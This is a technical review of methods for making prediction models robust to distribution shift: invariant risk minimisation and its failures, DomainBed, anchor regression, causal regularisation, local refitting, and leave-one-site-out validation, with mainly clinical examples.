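When the data are a non-linear function of the features, even E > d gives no such guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the stable features for inputs resembling the training data, and all the features for other inputs. It can match the best stable predictor on all but a fraction e^(−d/8) of the training data, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly every input, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough. IRM's objective therefore does not exclude such a model, although training might not find it.

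### When the penalty is too weak

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its zero-slope condition is easier to satisfy than the original constraint. Kamath and colleagues show this with two features that stand for shape and colour. Each equals the label (+1 or −1), except that its sign is sometimes flipped at random. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one source environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the target. The table gives the expected loss, which is half the squared error.

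| Method | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with zero slope required | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel out in the slope. More source environments would not help if colour were wrong less than 28% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images with similar probabilities, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder in practice.

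Sampling error can also make the method fail. In another example, with three source environments, requiring a zero slope gave the right predictor. But when Kamath and colleagues changed the flip probabilities by 0.005 or less, as a finite sample might, the method predicted zero for every input. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose its value.

Even with its original constraint, IRM can select a poor predictor when several satisfy the constraint. In one of their examples, a stable predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and another has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in every source environment, IRM selects the second, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive.

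### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for training models to work in new environments, but had tested them on different datasets with different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They compared fourteen methods, including IRM and ordinary training, on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time. For each method and held-out environment they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

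They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and compared three rules:

- **Source validation:** choose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out cases from the source environments.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation:** choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on source environments left out of training.
- **Target validation:** choose the settings with the highest accuracy on cases from the target environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid test, because it uses data that a developer would not have.

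Under each rule, no method's average accuracy was more than one percentage point above that of ordinary training, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The choice of rule mattered more, since target validation raised the average for ordinary training by 2.3 points. The effect was largest on the coloured digits. The 2020 preprint of the DomainBed study, which covered nine methods, gives these accuracies, averaged over the three possible held-out environments:

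| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when its settings were tuned on target data. A developer who validates on source data would favour models that use colour, because colour raises accuracy in the source environments.

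The kind of shift in these datasets helps explain why ordinary training did so well. In most of them, the environments differ in how the images look, but people would give the same picture the same label in every environment. P(Y | X) is then nearly stable when X is the whole image, so a model has less to gain from discarding information. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested this explanation for the success of ordinary training on images that people label by eye. DomainBed's results are less informative about cases like the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, where the rate of disease differed greatly between hospitals.

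### Large pretrained models

For everything except the digit datasets, DomainBed used ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. CLIP, a later model, learned from far more data by matching images with their captions. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training in DomainBed averaged 85.5% accuracy with source validation. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% for ordinary training of a linear classifier on features from a large CLIP model. A method that also gave the classifier information about the environment had the same score, and with a smaller CLIP model it raised accuracy only from 96.7% to 96.8%. Replacing the pretrained model therefore had a much larger effect than changing the training method.

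Training methods can still matter on harder tests. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an accuracy of 70.3% for a CLIP model with no further training, 74.3% after ordinary training and 79.0% after merging models trained on the source environments. Three other recent methods scored between 78.5% and 78.8%. With a weaker CLIP model, merging reached 70.9% and a method for finding features common to all environments reached 70.7%.

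It is hard to tell from these scores how well a model will do in new environments. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that data leakage often compromises such tests, because a model like CLIP may have seen similar images during pretraining. If it has seen similar sketches, high accuracy on sketches is weak evidence about its accuracy on images from an unfamiliar hospital scanner. The paper also warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between environments could make it forget useful features. It proposes training the model to recognise the environment while keeping that information separate from the classification.

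### When the target causes the features

Arjovsky and colleagues link IRM to the direct causes of the target, which are the safest features when any mechanism except the one producing the target may change. But in diagnosis, the disease usually causes the symptoms. If every recorded feature is an effect of the disease, a model restricted to causes has no features to use and gives every patient the same probability. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a version of the coloured digits where none of the features cause the label. IRM did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, although a greyscale model worked perfectly.

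An effect of Y can still be a stable feature if its own mechanism does not change, like X3 in the small model. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, use this to learn from images. They assume that Y affects the image X, that other factors Z, such as its style, also affect it, and that a hidden confounder U links Y to Z:

Y → X ← Z, with Y ← U → Z

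Only the distribution of U differs between environments. This changes the association between disease and style but leaves intact the way disease appears in the part of the image that Z does not affect. Call that part a, and the part affected by Z b. Their model implies that a and b are independent given Y, so for a yes/no target Bayes' rule gives

log odds of Y = log prior odds + log [P(a | Y=1) / P(a | Y=0)] + log [P_e(b | Y=1) / P_e(b | Y=0)].

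Only the last term depends on the association that changes. Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia, and a shadow on the lung is eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The odds of pneumonia for a patient with a shadow are 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%. If a text label on the image is three times as common in pneumonia patients as in other patients at one hospital, the label raises this probability to 86%. If it is a third as common at another hospital, the label lowers the probability to 40%. A model that ignores the label gives 67% at both hospitals.

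Nobody tells the algorithm which parts of the image are a and b. It learns a stable predictor g(X) and a second representation h(X), and combines them as

f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e h(X),

where the matrix M_e is different for each environment. Training rewards low loss for g alone and for the combination, and penalises correlation between the two terms among cases with the same label. At a new hospital, a developer can use g immediately and fit the environment-specific part later from a few labelled cases.

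The penalty does not guarantee the right division, because other pairs of g and h may also be independent given Y, and the algorithm checks only a weaker condition than independence. Jiang and Veitch also assume that a has no effect on b. If the overall rate of disease changes, g may no longer be the best stable predictor, although they found that it still helped.

### Learning without a known causal structure

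A developer may not know whether the target causes the features or the reverse. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents SaCRL, a method designed to determine this during training. It covers three causal structures, each implying that a different distribution should be the same in every environment.

| Structure | Distribution that should not change |
|---|---|
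| The target causes the features | P(Φ(X) \| Y) |
| The features cause the target, and a hidden confounder affects the features | P(Y \| Φ(X)) |
| Some features cause the target, and a hidden confounder links the target to its effects | P(Φ(X)) |

Enforcing the wrong condition can remove useful information. For example, if a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, a representation with the same distribution at both cannot fully reflect who has the disease.

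SaCRL measures how much the current representation violates each condition, using a statistic that is zero only when two variables are independent. If V_k is the violation for structure k, that structure receives a weight proportional to exp(−βV_k). The training objective combines the loss in the worst environments with a penalty based on these weights. Gradually increasing β concentrates the weight on the structure whose condition the representation comes closest to satisfying.

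On simulated data, the method identified the correct structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 cases and at least 95% with 5,000. On five harder problems that Behnam and Wang built from published causal graphs, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs. The results on images are less convincing. On the coloured digits, SaCRL was 45.2% accurate in the target environment, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM, but guessing would give 50%. Behnam and Wang say IRM got this result because it enforces the wrong condition. This is doubtful, because the digit shapes and the labels have the same joint distribution in every environment, so a representation of shape alone satisfies all three conditions.

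SaCRL also had the highest average accuracy on three DomainBed datasets, beating ordinary training by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength by accuracy in the target environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject as a valid test. They also used a small pretrained network without training it further, and SaCRL's average on PACS was only 64.3%. When they trained the whole network and held out the photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. On PACS, SaCRL selected different structures depending on which environment they held out, and a statistical test rejected all three conditions every time.

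## Deciding how much local accuracy to give up for stability

A stable predictor leaves out information that improves accuracy in the training environment. In the intensive care study by Subbaswamy and Saria, fully protecting the model against shift lowered its AUC by 0.19 at the training hospital. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends mainly on how much new environments will differ from the old ones and whether anyone can adjust the model after deployment.

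### The trade-off in the small model

In the small model (Y = X1 + e and X2 = θY + h), let X1 have variance 1 everywhere. The stable predictor X1 is wrong by e, so its expected squared error is 1 for every θ. A developer who trains on both features where θ = 1 gets the predictor (X1 + X2)/2. At a hospital with a different θ, its error is

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = ½ [ (1 − θ)X1 + (2 − θ)e − h ],

so its expected squared error is

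((1 − θ)² + (2 − θ)² + 1) / 4.

This is 0.5 at θ = 1 and 3.5 at θ = −1. The full predictor beats the stable one only when θ is between 0.38 and 2.62. It performs better after a rise in θ than after an equal fall, because a higher θ makes X2 more informative even though the weights are no longer ideal.

A developer who knows roughly how much θ varies can compare the predictors' average errors. If θ is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation s, the full predictor's average error is (1 + s²)/2, which is lower than the other predictor's average error of 1 when s is below 1. At s = 1 the two tie on average, even though the full predictor is better in about two thirds of environments, because it is worse by a larger margin in the rest.

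Neither predictor is the best choice on average. If X2 has weight b and X1 has weight 1 − b, the average error is

1 − 2b + 2(1 + s²)b²,

which is lowest at b = 1 / (2(1 + s²)). At s = 1 this gives X2 a weight of 0.25 and an average error of 0.75.

| Weight on X2 | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = −1 | Average, s = 0.5 | Average, s = 1 | Average, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stable) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
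| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.88 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 (full) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 2.5 |

The best weight shrinks as s grows but never reaches zero, so a developer who cares about the average should always give X2 some weight. If the goal is instead to limit the worst case over all values of θ, the developer should drop X2, since any nonzero weight leaves the error with no upper limit.

### General results and a test on bike rentals

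In *A Universal Hierarchy*, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove three results of this kind for linear models with normal noise. They compare the stable predictor with an oracle, the best possible predictor for each environment. In the small model, the oracle knows the local θ and has an error of 1/(1 + θ²).

- The stable predictor has the same expected squared error in every environment.
- Where all the unstable effects are zero, the best stable predictor is as good as the oracle. In the small model, both have an error of 1 at θ = 0.
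- If there is a single unstable effect and the oracle can use it, the oracle's error approaches zero as the effect grows stronger.

The stable predictor therefore gives up the most accuracy where the unstable association is strongest, whatever its direction. At θ = 3 and θ = −3, the oracle's error is only 0.1. The first result relies on the normal distribution, which makes every patient equally hard to predict. If older patients were harder to predict, a stable model would have a higher error in an older population.

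Subbaswamy and colleagues also propose a way to put unstable features back. The developer starts with the stable features and draws many possible environments from a distribution that seems plausible. The algorithm then adds whichever remaining feature most reduces the average error over these environments, and stops when no addition helps. They tested it on a simulated system with one unstable coefficient. The coefficient's mean was 5, its value in training, and they raised its standard deviation from 1 to 4. The model with every feature was closer to the oracle on average than the stable model until the standard deviation reached about 3.1, but its worst error was higher at every setting. The model built by the algorithm also had a higher worst error than the stable model up to about 3.3, because the algorithm selects features by average error.

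For a test on real data, they reused the hourly bike rentals from their work on graph surgery. They trained random forests on each season in turn, with 100 random splits, and tested them on held-out hours from that season and on the other three seasons. One model used all four weather features, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had accepted as stable.

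| Mean squared error | All features | Stable subset |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the source season | 37 | 41 |
| Mean in the other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range in the other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The full model was more accurate on average even in seasons it had not been trained on, but its errors varied three times as much. The comparison somewhat favours the stable model, because Subbaswamy and colleagues chose its features using data from all four seasons, which a developer would not have. They also suspect that the mechanism producing the rentals changes between seasons, in which case even this subset of features is not strictly stable.

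### Protection against shifts of a limited size

Full stability guards against shifts of any size, including many that will never happen, such as a 500-point disagreement between two hospitals' blood pressure monitors, which may really differ by 5. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that lets the developer set the size of shift to guard against. The method needs an anchor, a recorded variable that helps explain differences within the training data and that none of the other variables affect. The hospital or the date can serve as one. The model doesn't need the anchor to make predictions.

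With the hospital as the anchor, the method chooses the coefficients of a linear model to minimise

average variance of the errors within hospitals + γ × average squared mean error of the hospitals.

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and setting γ = 0 ignores all differences between hospital averages. As γ grows, the method pushes the mean error at every hospital towards zero. To fit the model, the developer centres the data, multiplies each hospital's average for every variable by √γ, leaves the patients' deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs an ordinary regression.

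In the version of the small model with X2 = Y + c + noise, where the offset c has mean zero and variance V across the source hospitals, anchor regression gives X2 the weight 1/(2 + γV) and X1 the remaining weight. The table shows the expected squared error at a new hospital when V = 1.

| γ | Weight on X2 | Error if c = 0 | Error if c = 2 | Error if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 6.75 |
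| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| No limit (stable) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 4, the error is at most 0.83 for any offset between −2 and 2, and no other linear predictor has a lower maximum over that range. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this in general. If the anchor A adds MA to the variables in the training data, the quantity that anchor regression minimises is exactly the worst-case risk over all additive shifts v with

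vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The guarantee covers shifts in the directions seen in the training data, up to √γ times their typical size in that data. It gives no protection against shifts in directions in which the source hospitals never differed.

The anchor may also affect the target directly, or affect a hidden confounder. Most methods for choosing stable features assume it does neither. Using only direct causes can be a poor choice in such cases. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted a hidden confounder in a simulated example, the true causal coefficient predicted worse than ordinary regression however large the shift. Using only direct causes can also be too cautious when the feature itself shifts. In another of their examples, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H is hidden. The causal coefficient is 1 and ordinary regression gives 1.67. If X moves by 1.8, their errors are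 5.00 and 4.66, while the best coefficient, 1.38, has an error of 4.24. Anchor regression finds this coefficient with γ = 3.24.

The guarantee covers shifts that add something to a variable, but not changes in the strength of an effect. In the original small model, where θ changes, every variable has a mean of zero at every hospital, so the mean errors are zero whatever the coefficients, and γ makes no difference. A developer therefore has to know what kind of shift to expect as well as how large it may be.

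To choose γ, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend holding out whole levels of the anchor, such as entire days, and minimising a high percentile of the error across them. This assumes that future differences will resemble past ones. In the bike rental data, with each day as a level, a γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10% below that of ordinary regression. For the 5th percentile, which describes the easiest days, the best γ was about 0.35. The 10% gain may be slightly overstated, because they chose γ and measured the gain on the same days. When Subbaswamy and colleagues held out whole seasons in the surgery experiment, anchor regression's average advantage was only about 1%.

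### When nobody recorded the source of the shift

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, do without an anchor. Their method needs a reference dataset and a second dataset in which some outside influence has shifted the features. If a predictor's expected squared error is R₀ in the first and R_A in the second, the method minimises

½(R_A + R₀) + (λ/2)(R_A − R₀).

The first term is the ordinary regression objective, with equal weight on the two datasets. The second penalises predictors that do worse under the shift. The solution has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts whose mean square is up to (1 + λ)/2 times that of the observed one. As λ grows, the solution approaches an earlier estimator called the causal Dantzig, which recovers the direct causal effects on Y if the shift affects enough of the features. Hidden confounders are allowed, but the shift must not act on Y directly.

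This method can respond to changes that do not affect the averages. Suppose the instrument at the second hospital is noisier than at the first, so that c in the example above varies from patient to patient with mean zero and variance 1. Both hospitals have the same averages, so anchor regression with the hospital as anchor would treat them as identical. For causal regularisation, R_A − R₀ equals the square of X2's weight. With λ = 7, that weight is 0.17, which is the best choice for extra noise with a variance of up to 4.

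The method requires additive shifts, as anchor regression does, and a reference dataset without them. Two hospitals that each have their own unusual practices don't fit these requirements well.

Kania and Wit use cross-validation to choose the λ that gives the smallest difference between the two errors on held-out data. They prove that, when the data are normally distributed, this method does as well as knowing the best λ once the sample is large enough. But the criterion does not account for average accuracy and is suited to unlimited shifts, so it leads to the causal Dantzig as the sample grows. A developer who expects only moderate shifts should set λ based on how large they expect those shifts to be.

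They tested causal regularisation on sales at a New York fish market, treating fair and stormy days as the two datasets, and on yeast gene activity with and without gene deletions. It had a lower error than the causal Dantzig in every comparison. They did not report ordinary regression's error in either case, so these tests cannot show whether the extra stability was worth having.

### Weighing average accuracy against variation

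Anchor regression and causal regularisation are derived from a model of the shift. de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, propose a rule for clinical data that makes no assumption about its cause. It adds predictors one at a time and scores each candidate model by leave-one-environment-out validation, with each study or hospital as an environment. The score is

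λ × mean error + (1 − λ) × τ,

where τ estimates how much the model's true error varies between studies, after allowing for chance. (This λ is unrelated to the one above.) With λ = 1 only the mean counts, and with λ = 0 only the variation does. The search stops when no addition improves the score.

de Jong and colleagues applied the rule to the diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 10,014 patients from 11 studies. They started from a model with three predictors. They also predicted atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 10,873 patients from 20 cohorts in a simulated dataset that imitates real ones. The last column gives the range in which the AUC would probably fall in a new study.

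| Task and criterion | Mean AUC | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombosis, original three predictors | 0.68 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Thrombosis, mean only | 0.81 | 0.70–0.89 |
| Thrombosis, mean and variation equally | 0.81 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Thrombosis, variation only | 0.81 | 0.71–0.89 |
| Fibrillation, mean only | 0.62 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Fibrillation, mean and variation equally | 0.62 | 0.46–0.75 |
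| Fibrillation, variation only | 0.58 | 0.51–0.65 |

For thrombosis, there was hardly any trade-off. Every version of the rule added D-dimer, a blood test for clot fragments, and the mean AUC was the same for all of them. For fibrillation, the developer must choose between a model that is better on average but could be worse than guessing in a new cohort, and one that is weak everywhere. De Jong and colleagues think neither is likely to work well in a new place without local adjustment. The figures may also make the method look better than it is, because the same studies were used to select the predictors and measure the results.

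A good AUC also does not guarantee correct probabilities. When the thrombosis model chosen by mean error gives a typical patient a 20% risk, the range for a new study implies a correct figure anywhere from about 5% to 49%. Choosing different predictors did not solve this. De Jong and colleagues say that hospitals will often still need to correct the model's intercept, which raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk together.

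### The case for local models

If every hospital has to adjust the model anyway, each one could go further and train its own. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers and journals put too much weight on whether a model works everywhere. Its example is a hypothetical model that predicts which patients at hospital A will catch a contagious infection. The model helps staff prevent outbreaks there but fails at hospital B, which lacks hospital A's policy of restricting antibiotics. The failure at hospital B is no reason for hospital A to stop using the model.

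They argue more broadly that local practice is often highly predictive. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model of mortality is largely a model of how doctors and families make that decision. Removing such information to make the model portable reduces its accuracy for the patients it was built to serve. The small model shows the same loss of accuracy. At a hospital where θ = −1, a model trained on plenty of local data has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the stable predictor and 3.5 for the full predictor imported from a hospital where θ = 1.

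In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, distinguishes two kinds of model. A model that predicts a biological outcome from biological measurements, such as the ten-year risk of heart disease, should work for everyone. A model of readmissions depends on how a hospital operates, and he would be suspicious if one worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He would prefer that hospitals share "recipes" for training and testing models instead of finished models.

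One reply is that a hospital also changes over time. Futoma and colleagues accept this, and say that hospital A would have to update its model if it ended its antibiotic policy. They therefore ask that any model be shown to work on later patients at the same hospital, and that staff monitor it afterwards. But some changes, like the new sepsis codes in the US, come without warning, and a model that relies on local practice is more vulnerable to them.

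Local training also doesn't protect against a change in how people use the model. The pneumonia model could still have learned the asthma rule if a hospital had trained it on its own patients. Futoma and colleagues themselves cite this case as a reason to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons.

Then there is the amount of data. If a hospital fits a linear regression with p normally distributed features to n local patients, its expected squared error on new patients is

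σ² (1 + p / (n − p − 1)),

where σ² is the error it would have with unlimited data. When σ² is 0.5, the local model beats a stable predictor with an error of 1 only if n is greater than 2p + 1. That is 6 patients for two features and 94 for the 46 variables in the pneumonia data. Rare outcomes raise the requirement well beyond this. De Jong and colleagues had to drop 8 of their 28 fibrillation cohorts because fewer than 50 patients had the condition or fewer than 50 did not. They designed their rule for places where local updating is difficult.

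Shah's distinction is useful but hard to apply in practice. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained could identify which hospital had taken a chest X-ray, even though an X-ray looks like a biological measurement. Futoma and colleagues say that broad use may be feasible in medical imaging, but cite the Zech study as a warning. They also agree that some models, such as those meant to explain a disease, should ignore local practice, and that only data from several hospitals can show whether a model generalises.

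A stable model can be adjusted to local data to different degrees. De Jong and colleagues list the possible revisions from smallest to largest: correcting the intercept, multiplying all the coefficients by one number, re-estimating each coefficient, and adding new predictors. Each needs more local outcomes than the last, so a small clinic might correct only the intercept while a large hospital refits the whole model.

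### Choosing the features once and refitting locally

A manufacturer may have to decide which sensors to build into a device before customers fit models to their own conditions. In *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026) look for a set of features that will be sufficient for every customer. They assume that each customer will use the lasso and that only the input distribution differs between customers.

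They represent a customer's environment by giving each of the developer's n training cases a weight between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with the weights adding up to n. For given weights w, the lasso sets the coefficient of feature j to zero if

| Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢ xᵢⱼ | < λ,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in case i, λ is the lasso's penalty, and αᵢ is proportional to the case's residual when the loss is squared error. Nobody can solve the lasso for infinitely many sets of weights. Hanada and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the left-hand side that holds for all of them, and discard a feature only if this bound is below λ. The method may keep sensors that no customer needs, but it never removes one that the lasso would select under any permitted weights.

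The guarantee covers only mild shifts. With δ = 0.2, a group that makes up 30% of the training cases can make up between 24% and 36% of a customer's cases. Since δ must be below 1, no group's share can double, so the guarantee doesn't cover a shift as large as the one in the chest X-ray study, where the rate of pneumonia was almost 30 times as high at one hospital as at another. It also doesn't cover any change in P(Y | X).

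In the small model, a developer should be wary of X2 if the fitted model will stay fixed, but should include it if every customer will refit, because X2 is informative wherever θ is not zero and each customer can learn the local relation.

### Using unstable features without local outcomes

Refitting normally requires outcomes, which can take years to arrive. In the small model, a hospital can refit without them because X1 and X2 are related only through Y. Substituting the equation for Y gives X2 = θX1 + θe + h, so the slope of X2 on X1 among the hospital's own patients is θ. The hospital can then use the best local predictor, (X1 + θX2)/(1 + θ²), whose error at θ = −1 is 0.5.

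*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) extends the idea to classification with a method called stable feature boosting. Jiang and Veitch had used labelled cases to fit the part of their model that depends on the environment. Stable feature boosting uses the stable model's predictions in place of those labels.

Take the earlier example in which 20% of patients have pneumonia, and suppose 80% of those with pneumonia have a shadow on the lung, compared with 10% of the others. A stable model that uses only the shadow gives a probability of 67% to patients who have one and 5% to the rest. At a new hospital, technicians add a text label to 20% of the images that show pneumonia and 60% of those that don't, but nobody there has any diagnoses yet. The hospital proceeds as follows:

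1. It averages the stable model's predictions over the patients whose images have the text label. The result is 14.7%, compared with 20% for all patients.
2. It corrects for the stable model's mistakes. Let Ŷ be a provisional diagnosis drawn at random with the probability that the stable model gives. If ε₁ and ε₀ are the probabilities that Ŷ is right for patients with and without pneumonia, then

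   P(Y=1 | label) = (P(Ŷ=1 | label) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

The stable model's probabilities are enough to estimate ε₁ = 0.54 and ε₀ = 0.89. The formula then converts 14.7% to 7.7%, the true rate among patients with the text label.
3. It combines the two sources of evidence by adding their log odds and subtracting the log odds of the overall rate. A patient with both a shadow and a text label gets a probability of 40%, which is correct for this hospital.

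The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled cases, the method reaches the best possible predictor from the two features if three conditions hold. P(Y | stable feature) must be the same at the new hospital, the stable feature must carry some information there, and the two features must be independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The stable model can be barely better than chance, but the method then needs more cases.

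The example would violate the first condition if pneumonia were more common at the new hospital. It would violate the third if technicians added the text label mainly to images of the sickest patients, who also have the clearest shadows. The method would then count the same evidence twice.

In a simulation that met the conditions, the unstable feature agreed with the label in 95% and 70% of cases in the two training environments but in only 10% at test. A model trained in the ordinary way was 9.9% accurate at test, and the stable predictor was 74.7% accurate. Adaptation without labels raised the stable predictor's accuracy to 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. In a second simulation, which broke the independence condition, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, and the researchers could not fully explain why. On the PACS images, adaptation raised accuracy by between 2.1 and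 2.9 percentage points in each of the four held-out environments. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, it made little difference, and all the methods performed about equally well once the researchers had tuned them properly.

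## Testing a finished model against shifts before deployment

A finished model needs a harder test than a random split of the source data, however the developer balanced accuracy against stability. A developer with data from several environments can hold out whole environments for testing. If the data comes from only one environment, the developer can still calculate how the model would perform if chosen parts of the distribution changed.

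### Leaving out one environment at a time

Medical statisticians call leave-one-environment-out validation internal–external validation. It has four steps:

1. Set aside all the data from one environment.
2. Build a model from the rest, repeating every choice of features and settings.
3. Measure the model's performance in the environment set aside.
4. Do the same for each environment in turn, then fit the final model to all the data.

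*Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) warns that leaving out individual patients in cross-validation gives overly optimistic results, because patients at the same hospital resemble each other and most of them remain in the training data. A model in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) gives each hospital its own intercept. In ordinary cross-validation, the model can learn a hospital's intercept from that hospital's other patients. For the 20 hospitals the researchers excluded from fitting, it had to predict without a hospital-specific intercept.

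The developer then averages the scores and reports how much they vary. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) tested two models on 1,945 people at eight research centres. One model predicted survival. Its C-index, the probability of ranking two patients in the right order, averaged 0.938, with a standard deviation of 0.023 between centres. The other predicted features of each patient's disease trajectory. On average, it explained 32% of the variation in the trajectory's starting level, but this ranged from 3% at the worst centre to 62% at the best. One centre supplied 41% of the people, so an average over patients would depend heavily on that centre. Giving each centre equal weight better describes performance at a typical centre.

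A developer should also check more than one measure of performance. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that held out each of five healthcare databases in turn. Combining models from the other four improved the ranking of patients in the held-out database, but the predicted risks were still poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the outcome occurred.

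### Predicting performance at the next site

The average score is a poor guide to any single new site. If k sites have a mean score m and a standard deviation s, an approximate 95% prediction interval for the next one is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from Student's distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval extends 5.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with three sites, 3.0 with five, 2.5 with eight and 2.1 with twenty. A handful of sites gives a wide interval mainly because it gives such a rough estimate of s.

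For the Alzheimer's survival model, the interval runs from 0.88 to just under 1. For the trajectory's starting level, it runs from −0.16 to 0.79, where a negative value means the model does worse than predicting the average for everyone. These intervals may be somewhat too wide, because chance variation within small centres also contributes to s. They also apply only if the next site resembles a random draw from the same kind of site. All eight sites were specialist research centres, so the intervals may not hold at an ordinary clinic.

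### Why a fall in performance does not reveal its cause

Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones. At the source hospital, where 20% of cases are severe, its overall error rate is 16%. At a held-out hospital, it is 28%. This could be because 60% of cases there are severe, with the error rates for mild and severe cases unchanged. Or the mix of patients could be the same, but a different laboratory method has raised the error rate for mild cases to 25%. Recalibrating the laboratory data would help only if the laboratory method caused the increase.

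With labelled cases from both hospitals, a developer can also examine what changed between them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents statistical tests that look for subgroups with a large drop in performance, then check whether a change in the features or in the outcome given the features explains the drop. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) estimates the size of each change and uses the estimates to bound the effect on the model's performance.

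Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift in the inputs is not enough to tell whether it matters. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. Their method reproduces both on older data with known outcomes to estimate the model's current performance and how much repairing the faults would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally made both estimates more accurate.

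A small drop in performance can also be misleading, because a model that was never useful has little to lose. For example, a model that gives every patient the same prediction may perform almost as well at a new hospital. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the movements of road users, therefore reports two scores. Quality compares a model with a naive one under the same shift, and stability compares the model with a version of itself that faced no shift.

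### Local or external validation

External validation tests a finished model on data from a different population from the training data. In *All models are local* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that medicine relies on it too much (a shorter version appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, 2023). Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and one or two datasets cannot represent every hospital that may buy the model. Epic, a medical software company, reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three healthcare systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adapt a new version to each hospital's patients.

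Youssef and colleagues propose recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own past records before deployment. The hospital then runs the model in "silent mode", recording its predictions and comparing them with what happens to the patients. It can use these data to adjust the model, and it repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use. Youssef and colleagues reject relying on a test at a similar hospital instead, because no validated measure of similarity exists and hospitals with similar patients may still work differently.

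This is a strong case for local testing but a weaker one for abandoning external validation. Youssef and colleagues accept that external validation builds confidence in a model for a well-defined population, though they suggest it may not be necessary. Developers have to decide whether a model is worth offering before any customer can test it, and hospitals which models are worth a trial. The studies that exposed the problems with Epic's model tested a finished product on new patients, much as external validation does.

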